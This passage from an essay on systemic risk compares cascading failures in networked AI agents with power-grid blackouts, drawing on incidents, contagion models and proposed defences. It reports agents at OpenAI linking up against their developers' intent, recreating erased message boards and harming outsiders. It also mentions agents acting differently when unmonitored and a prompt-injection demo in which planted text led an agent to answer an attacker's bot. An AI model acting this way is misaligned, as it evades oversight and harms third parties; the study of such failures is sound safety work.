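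Load then moved onto equipment that was still working. Amazon's load balancers, which divide incoming requests among servers, test each server and stop using those that fail. New servers were failing these tests because their network settings had not yet arrived. The testing system became overloaded, and automatic controls took working capacity out of service. Customers' requests failed where too little capacity remained. Like protective relays, the controls acted only on local signs of a fault. Engineers restored the working capacity by switching off the automatic removal.

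There is less evidence that users leaving one AI service have overloaded another. ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity all had outages on 4 June 2024. Press reports suggested that people who could not reach ChatGPT had turned to the other two, but no published investigation established this.

Many AI agents using the same service heavily can also overload it, even if no earlier failure has shifted work onto it from another service. OpenAI reports that heavy traffic from its agents made the shared package store unavailable on 4 July 2026, four days before the main message board appeared.

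### What network researchers have observed and what they infer

Several research groups argue that testing AI systems one at a time will miss failures like these. Hammond and colleagues distinguish three ways groups of agents can fail. Agents with the same goal may coordinate badly, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents that should compete may collude. The researchers list factors that make such failures more likely, including errors that propagate, changes in the connections between agents, and correlated failures among similar agents. They draw on real events, earlier research and their own experiments, including a case study of falsehoods and bias spreading through AI networks.

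In 2025 the paper could still describe groups of advanced agents as relatively rare and often highly controlled. The incident at OpenAI supports the paper's concern that developers test systems in isolation even though those systems will later interact. The incident does not fit neatly into the paper's three kinds of failure, because the agents cooperated well and the harm fell on outsiders and on the test itself. Collusion comes closest, although OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, not to compete.

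The argument that AI failures could spread into power, water or transport rests mostly on scenarios. Thapa and colleagues describe an AI assistant that advises a transmission grid operator. An attacker corrupts one of the assistant's information sources, and it recommends an unsafe switching action. The operator, tired and under time pressure, accepts the recommendation, which puts more stress on neighbouring systems. Each step is plausible, particularly since E.ON Netz's staff made a harmful switching decision in 2006 without any AI. But the example is hypothetical, and their review of existing literature doesn't measure how often such a sequence happens.

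*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) also constructs scenarios, including one about a power grid run with the help of AI agents. Agents trading electricity may all react in the same way and make prices unstable, or may learn to keep prices high without any agreement. Agents may also begin to communicate in ways nobody designed. Agents at OpenAI did this within a year, although in a computer test rather than an electricity market. That makes this part of the scenario more credible, but it provides little evidence about whether the rest would happen on a grid.

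Kolt and colleagues start from the general behaviour of complex systems. In their example, a power cut causes internet outages, which then cause further power cuts, and they write that similar effects "could—and perhaps already do—arise" in AI. They also imagine an AI system that controls the water supply cooling the data centres on which AI depends, so that one fault could damage both. They think AI systems with few connections probably pose less severe risks, which is reasonable for cascades but does not hold for a shared defect that unconnected systems can already have.

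Xing and Lin divide an AI system into eleven layers, from hardware and power at the bottom to agents at the top. They expect failures to travel upwards more often than downwards, because each layer depends on those below it. The Amazon outage fits this, since a fault in address records disabled services built on the database. OpenAI's outage of 4 July spread downwards from the agents to the package store they shared. Two incidents are too few to show which direction is more common.

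The claim that AI networks are prone to rare but very large failures has the least direct evidence. There appears to be no public record of failures in groups of AI agents comparable to the North American blackout reports, and the few well-documented incidents became known because they were serious.

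## Whether the grid comparison holds for AI

The worst industrial accidents have killed thousands of people, and it is tempting to treat them as a guide to the worst that an AI accident could do. The history of blackouts suggests an argument against this, with three premises:

1. An accident that releases a stored hazard can do no more damage than the store allows.
2. A failure in a power grid can spread through its connections and affect far more people than anything stored at the starting point could.
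3. AI systems are connected too.

The death tolls of past industrial accidents don't set an upper limit for AI accidents. Someone can accept this and still expect every AI accident to be small, because the lack of a limit isn't evidence of how much damage AI accidents will do.

### Stored hazards and past death tolls

The premise about stores is nearly true by definition, but limiting the quantity released does not by itself limit deaths. The same tank kills more people if a town has grown up around it, and a fire can spread from one store to the next. Both raise the maximum death toll, but there is still a maximum, which an engineer can estimate from the stores within reach and the number of people nearby.

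A better objection concerns the word "past". The inventory and the surroundings limit how bad a chemical accident can be, and the worst possible leak may not have happened yet. Past tolls therefore don't cap even future chemical accidents, and the conclusion would hold without the grid comparison. The grid adds a mechanism, because it shows how an accident can grow beyond its starting point even where every local store is tiny.

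The evidence for the premise about grids concerns how many people blackouts affect, but the conclusion concerns deaths. The blackouts of 2003, 2012 and 2025 affected tens or hundreds of millions of people, yet the estimates of excess deaths for New York and Spain are below 200 each. The leak at Bhopal killed thousands of people in one city, so judged by known deaths alone, the chemical plant was far more dangerous than the grids.

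Connections let a failure spread beyond the place where it starts, but the death toll also depends on how badly the failure harms each person. An epidemic can start from a few infectious particles, and epidemics have killed millions because they spread and each infection is dangerous. Harm that spreads through connections can therefore kill more people than any industrial accident, but blackouts alone don't prove this. For an AI accident to kill that many people, it would have to spread widely and cause serious harm in many of the places it reached.

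### How connected AI systems are

The premise about AI is the most open to doubt. For *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups for the Australian government, and found that organisations rarely connect agents on purpose. Many firms run several agents, but mostly as separate tools whose output a person or a program can check. Agents that deal with customers usually follow a fixed procedure. When one passes a query to another, often only one is active at a time and it receives the whole original request, which leaves little room for misunderstanding. The main exception is programming, where a coordinating agent may start several other agents to handle parts of a job.

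The consultations covered only some of the firms in a fast-changing market. But the finding deserves some weight, because it makes the report's own subject look less urgent.

The grid comparison covers only deliberate connections. In July 2026, OpenAI meant to keep its agents apart, but they connected themselves through a shared store of software packages. Reid and colleagues note that agents working for different people in a firm can affect one another through shared documents, calendars and code. They also describe a demonstration in which Zenity Labs planted instructions in text that an agent would read. The agent set up a new chat connection and began answering messages from the attacker's bot.

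AI agents may share a defect even if they never communicate. Hammond and colleagues point out that software is easy to duplicate, so a developer can spread the cost of training a model over millions of running copies. This makes identical copies the cheapest way to use AI, but they can all make the same mistake at once, which a company's human employees rarely do.

Any claim that agents will form a dense network across organisations is a forecast. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect the network to remain sparse if putting agents to work stays expensive. They think it could grow faster than the safety measures around it if standard protocols for connecting agents reduce the cost to almost nothing. The researchers work at Google DeepMind, and Google developed one of those protocols, so they are well informed but have a stake in the outcome.

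The premise of the grid comparison holds today for shared models and services, but only in some places for agents that exchange messages. That is enough to support the conclusion, because one shared defect can already reach millions of computers, as CrowdStrike's faulty file did in 2024.

### Copies, distance and borders

When a power line trips, its electricity has to flow through the remaining lines. The total is fixed, so if 800 MW spreads over eight lines instead of two, each line receives a quarter as much. A message between AI agents is different because the recipient can ignore it, and the sender can copy it to eight agents without weakening any of the copies.

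Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, calculated how much free copying matters. In the simplest version of their model every agent has k links, and the propagation rate when an error first appears is

λ = q × τ × k

Here τ measures how much an agent in error exposes each neighbour before it is corrected, and q is the chance that an exposed agent adopts the error. With τ = 0.12 and q = 1/3, λ is 0.64 if each agent has 16 links and 1.2 if each has 30. In simulations of 32 agents with these values, the chance that an error spread to at least seven agents rose from 4.6 percent with 16 links each to 19.6 percent with 30.

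The result changes if each sender has a fixed number of messages to divide among its neighbours. Then λ = q × b, where b is the total exposure the sender can cause, and λ no longer depends on the number of links. This is closer to a grid, where each surviving line takes a smaller share of the load when more lines survive. In the simulations, the number of links still affected the chance of a large outbreak, so λ alone does not determine that chance.

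A small test with a real language model suggested the same thing. Niu and colleagues connected six copies of Grok 4.3 with two, four or five links each and planted an error in one. Over 36 tasks, a third of the agents that received the error directly adopted it in every layout, so it passed to an average of 0.67, 1.33 and 1.67 other agents respectively. On 12 tasks followed to the end, the error reached a fifth of the other agents when each agent had two links, and a third when each had four or five. It did not take over the group even when it initially passed to more than one agent, though six agents are too few to show what would happen among thousands.

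Errors copy easily between AI agents, but agents can offset this by rejecting them. *From Spark to Fire* found that a plainly stated falsehood almost never corrupted the final result in most settings. Falsehoods did far more damage when the researchers disguised them to suit the agents' roles. Because errors can be copied, AI cascades are likely to be larger than a grid's if agents believe whatever they receive, but smaller if agents check it first.

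Distance also affects grids and AI networks differently. In a grid, high voltage weakens with distance, although rerouted power can overload lines far away. Messages between agents don't weaken with distance, but an error can weaken as it passes through more agents if some of them correct it. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a paper on medical AI agents, reports earlier work in which groups sharing one pool of information were the most vulnerable to cascades, while decentralised groups absorbed local errors before they spread. A shared pool puts every agent one step away from every error, as the message board at OpenAI did. Where agents use such pools, large failures are more likely because physical distance doesn't weaken errors.

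Grid operators know where their interconnection ends. Some software failures also have a known boundary: CrowdStrike's file could crash only Windows computers running the company's product. A network of AI agents that exchange messages may have no known boundary. Reid and colleagues describe how planted instructions could pass between agents in different organisations while each organisation sees only a small oddity, such as an unexpected request to a service. The records that would reveal the whole chain belong to separate companies. One assessment they cite counted 506 attempts to plant instructions in 72 hours on a single social platform for AI agents, though this figure doesn't show how many succeeded.

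A grid operator can calculate the worst case for a blackout by adding up the load of the interconnection. Nobody can do the same for networked AI without knowing how far a failure could spread, though it might stop after two companies.

### Faulty agents that keep acting

A tripped line affects the rest of the grid only because it has stopped carrying power. A faulty agent can keep sending messages and running programs. It can also delegate work to other agents, so stopping it may not be enough. AI failures could therefore be larger and last longer. *Distributional AGI Safety* argues that overseers need to track every task an agent has delegated so that they can stop those tasks too.

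In another respect, AI agents are easier to stop than power lines. Pausing an agent that drafts advertisements, for example, doesn't overload anything else, as disconnecting a line can. This advantage disappears when people depend on the agent's work, or when its tasks move to another service that is already busy.

Agents also adapt. A relay's settings stay the same until someone changes them, so an engineer can study a cascade afterwards and correct them. When OpenAI erased its agents' messages in July 2026, new message boards appeared within two days. Reid and colleagues recommend keeping the conditions that trigger automatic limits secret, so that agents don't learn to stay just below them. They also suggest testing whether an agent behaves differently when told that nobody is monitoring it, a test that grid equipment doesn't need. Adaptation can limit failures too, when agents learn to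 check one another's work, but it makes any fixed defence less reliable.

Speed does not put AI at a special disadvantage compared with a grid, although Reid and colleagues treat it as another new danger because a failure could spread among agents faster than people can intervene. The European and Indian grids broke apart within seconds, which is why operators leave the first response to relays. The attack by OpenAI's agents lasted days, which gave people ample time to act if they had understood what was happening. Speed is a reason to automate some defences for AI, but not to expect larger failures than in a grid.

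An AI failure may do less lasting damage than a blackout, or more. Blackouts usually leave power stations and lines intact, so operators can restore supply within hours or days. Software can recover even faster if someone has kept a working copy. But restoring the software does not retrieve leaked data, recover stolen money or repair a machine that an agent has damaged. Reid and colleagues suggest cancellation periods for valuable transactions, during which people could reverse an agent's mistake. That would help with payments and contracts, but it would not undo the harm from a wrong dose of medicine.

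### Reach multiplied by harm

Most of these differences affect how far an AI failure spreads. A rough estimate of severity also has to include the harm at each place:

severity = systems reached × harm per system

The table compares three imaginary accidents. All the numbers are invented.

| Imaginary accident | Systems reached | Deaths per system | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas leak at one chemical plant | 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
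| Faulty update to office assistants | 10,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| Faulty update to hospital dosing software | 20,000 | 1 in 5 | 4,000 |

The faulty update to the office assistants reaches ten million times as many systems as the gas leak but causes a twentieth as many deaths. To match the leak, it would have to kill someone at one system in 5,000. The dosing software reaches far fewer systems than the office assistants but causes forty times as many deaths. Blackouts resemble the office assistants because they reach many people but kill few of them. At New York's 2003 rate of about 11 deaths per million residents, a blackout would have to reach about 180 million people to kill 2,000.

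Multiplying the harm per system by the number of systems that fail is too simple in at least one way, because the harm per system can rise as more systems fail. If dosing software fails in one hospital, patients can go to another, but if it fails in every hospital in a region, they can't, and more patients die at each one.

For now, many firms limit severity by not giving agents wide freedom in high-stakes work. In the consultations by Reid and colleagues, firms gave agents the most freedom in internal work whose results someone could check, and strictly limited agents that dealt with customers. But consumers can run agents with broad freedom without consulting a risk department. Thapa and colleagues warn that operators of critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than they are developing ways to assure its safety. They also describe "shadow AI", which staff use without approval or records.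 An engineer who asks an unapproved chatbot to diagnose a fault in a water plant raises the possible harm per system, and the people responsible for safety may not know about it.

When an AI controls another system, its mistakes could also do as much harm as a failure of that system. Darius and colleagues give the example of a sudden, catastrophic risk in which a mistake in an AI-run smart grid causes a widespread blackout. People would die in the same ways as in any other blackout, and the AI would have made the outage more likely, wider or longer. The example is hypothetical, but a software error could plausibly cause physical harm this way.

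### Grid defences and proposals for AI

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from Google DeepMind, contains the AI proposal closest to an asynchronous tie. Agents would trade in a "sandbox economy", a set of digital markets partly separated from the human economy. The main design choice is permeability, or how far events on one side can affect the other. For example, agents might use their own currency and exchange it for ordinary money only under certain rules. A crash among agents would then be less likely to drain people's savings.

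The paper's warning example is the flash crash of 2010, when automated trading is thought to have set off a sudden collapse in US share prices. Reid and colleagues put the temporary loss at roughly 1 trillion dollars. The crash is evidence that simple programs can destabilise a market quickly, but not that a partition between agents and people would contain the damage.

*Virtual Agent Economies* argues that a fully sealed sandbox would be useless, because agents are only valuable if they can deal with people and ordinary businesses. *Distributional AGI Safety* calls this the leakage problem, since every useful channel is also a possible route for a failure. It proposes monitored gateways between groups of agents, and human approval before their output affects the outside world. The researchers concede that people may not be able to check so many interactions, and say that developers need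 to build and test prototypes, starting with narrow uses.

An asynchronous tie limits the loss to a known number of megawatts, but the number of messages between AI systems is a poor measure of the damage they can do. One message can contain an instruction that does more damage than a million others. A cap on the number of messages is therefore weaker protection than a cap on megawatts.

Restricting the form of messages may work better. Reid and colleagues suggest that agents exchange structured data instead of free text, and that an agent that cannot take actions first rewrite any outside material in its own words. Asynchronous ties between grids are similarly selective, passing power but not frequency. Reid and colleagues present these measures as options for firms to consider, without claiming that any is sufficient.

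The counterpart to load shedding is an automatic **circuit breaker**, which slows or stops agents when their activity looks dangerous. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes several levels of response. A sudden rise in transactions might first lead to higher fees or a limit on requests from particular agents. In an emergency, the system would pause all non-essential activity until someone had classified the problem. Reid and colleagues add compulsory delays between an agent's decision and its effect on a market, to give others time to respond.

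Stock exchanges already use circuit breakers, but neither paper reports testing this design on AI agents. Caution is reasonable because India's load-shedding relays also looked sufficient on paper. An AI company whose agents earn money would have little reason to maintain a breaker that mainly protected others. For this reason, Reid and colleagues expect voluntary restraint to fail when agents compete for a shared resource, and they want the shared platform's operator to enforce the limits.

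Experiments offer some evidence on what a circuit breaker for networked AI would have to do. In *From Spark to Fire*, detecting an error did not reliably contain it unless the system also undid the error's effects or isolated the affected agents. The most effective defence traced where each claim came from and checked doubtful ones before passing them on, without changing the links between agents. Later corrections were also less effective, because agents had built more work on the error.

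This agrees with Kolt and colleagues, who argue that regulators of complex systems may do the most good by acting early, even though that is when they have the least information. They compare early action to closing borders before a disease has spread. Grid operators who shed load by hand face the same problem.

The N-1 criterion is harder to apply to AI agents. Grid operators can use it because they can list the grid's components and have equations that predict where power will flow after any one component fails. No comparable equations exist for agents. The formula from Niu and colleagues suggests a rougher rule of limiting the number of links so that λ stays below 1.

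Limiting the number of links also limits how many answers each agent can compare. Niu and colleagues illustrate this with 32 agents that are each right 65 percent of the time and take a majority vote with their neighbours. Each agent needs at least 16 links to be right 90 percent of the time. With the earlier values of τ = 0.12 and q = 1/3, λ stays below 1 only if each agent has fewer than 25 links, so a network in which every agent has 16 to 24 links meets both requirements. If q doubles to 2/3, each agent can have at most 12 links, and no network meets both.

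The calculation assumes that agents make independent mistakes. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so extra links would improve accuracy less than the example suggests. Xing and Lin's proposal to build redundancy within and between the layers of AI systems has the same weakness, because a backup that runs on the same model may fail together with the system it should replace. An N-1 rule for agents would not cover such failures either, because identical agents are likely to fail in large numbers at once.

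The two German companies lacked agreed settings in 2006. Reid and colleagues find that who can enforce such agreements among AI agents depends on who governs the agents. A company that owns all its agents can impose one set of rules and keep complete records. Members of a shared platform can agree on rules for identifying agents and joining up their records. The proposals are hardest to apply on the open internet, where nobody can impose such an agreement and it is least certain how far a failure extends. Protection there depends on voluntary standards and on treating every unknown agent as untrustworthy.

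Thapa and colleagues propose **bounded deployment**, which limits an AI system's authority, its connections and how far the consequences of a failure can spread. It also includes human approval and a way to undo changes. This addresses both parts of the severity estimate, because fewer connections reduce reach and less authority reduces harm per system. They draw this design principle from a review of existing work and do not test how well it would contain a failure.

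Limiting an AI agent's authority caps the harm it can do, much as the quantity in a chemical store caps the harm from an accident there. If an agent can spend at most 500 dollars, and the payment system enforces the limit, one faulty agent cannot lose more. But 10,000 copies with the same fault could together lose 5 million dollars. Capping losses reliably therefore requires limiting the total that all the copies can spend, as well as what each one can spend.
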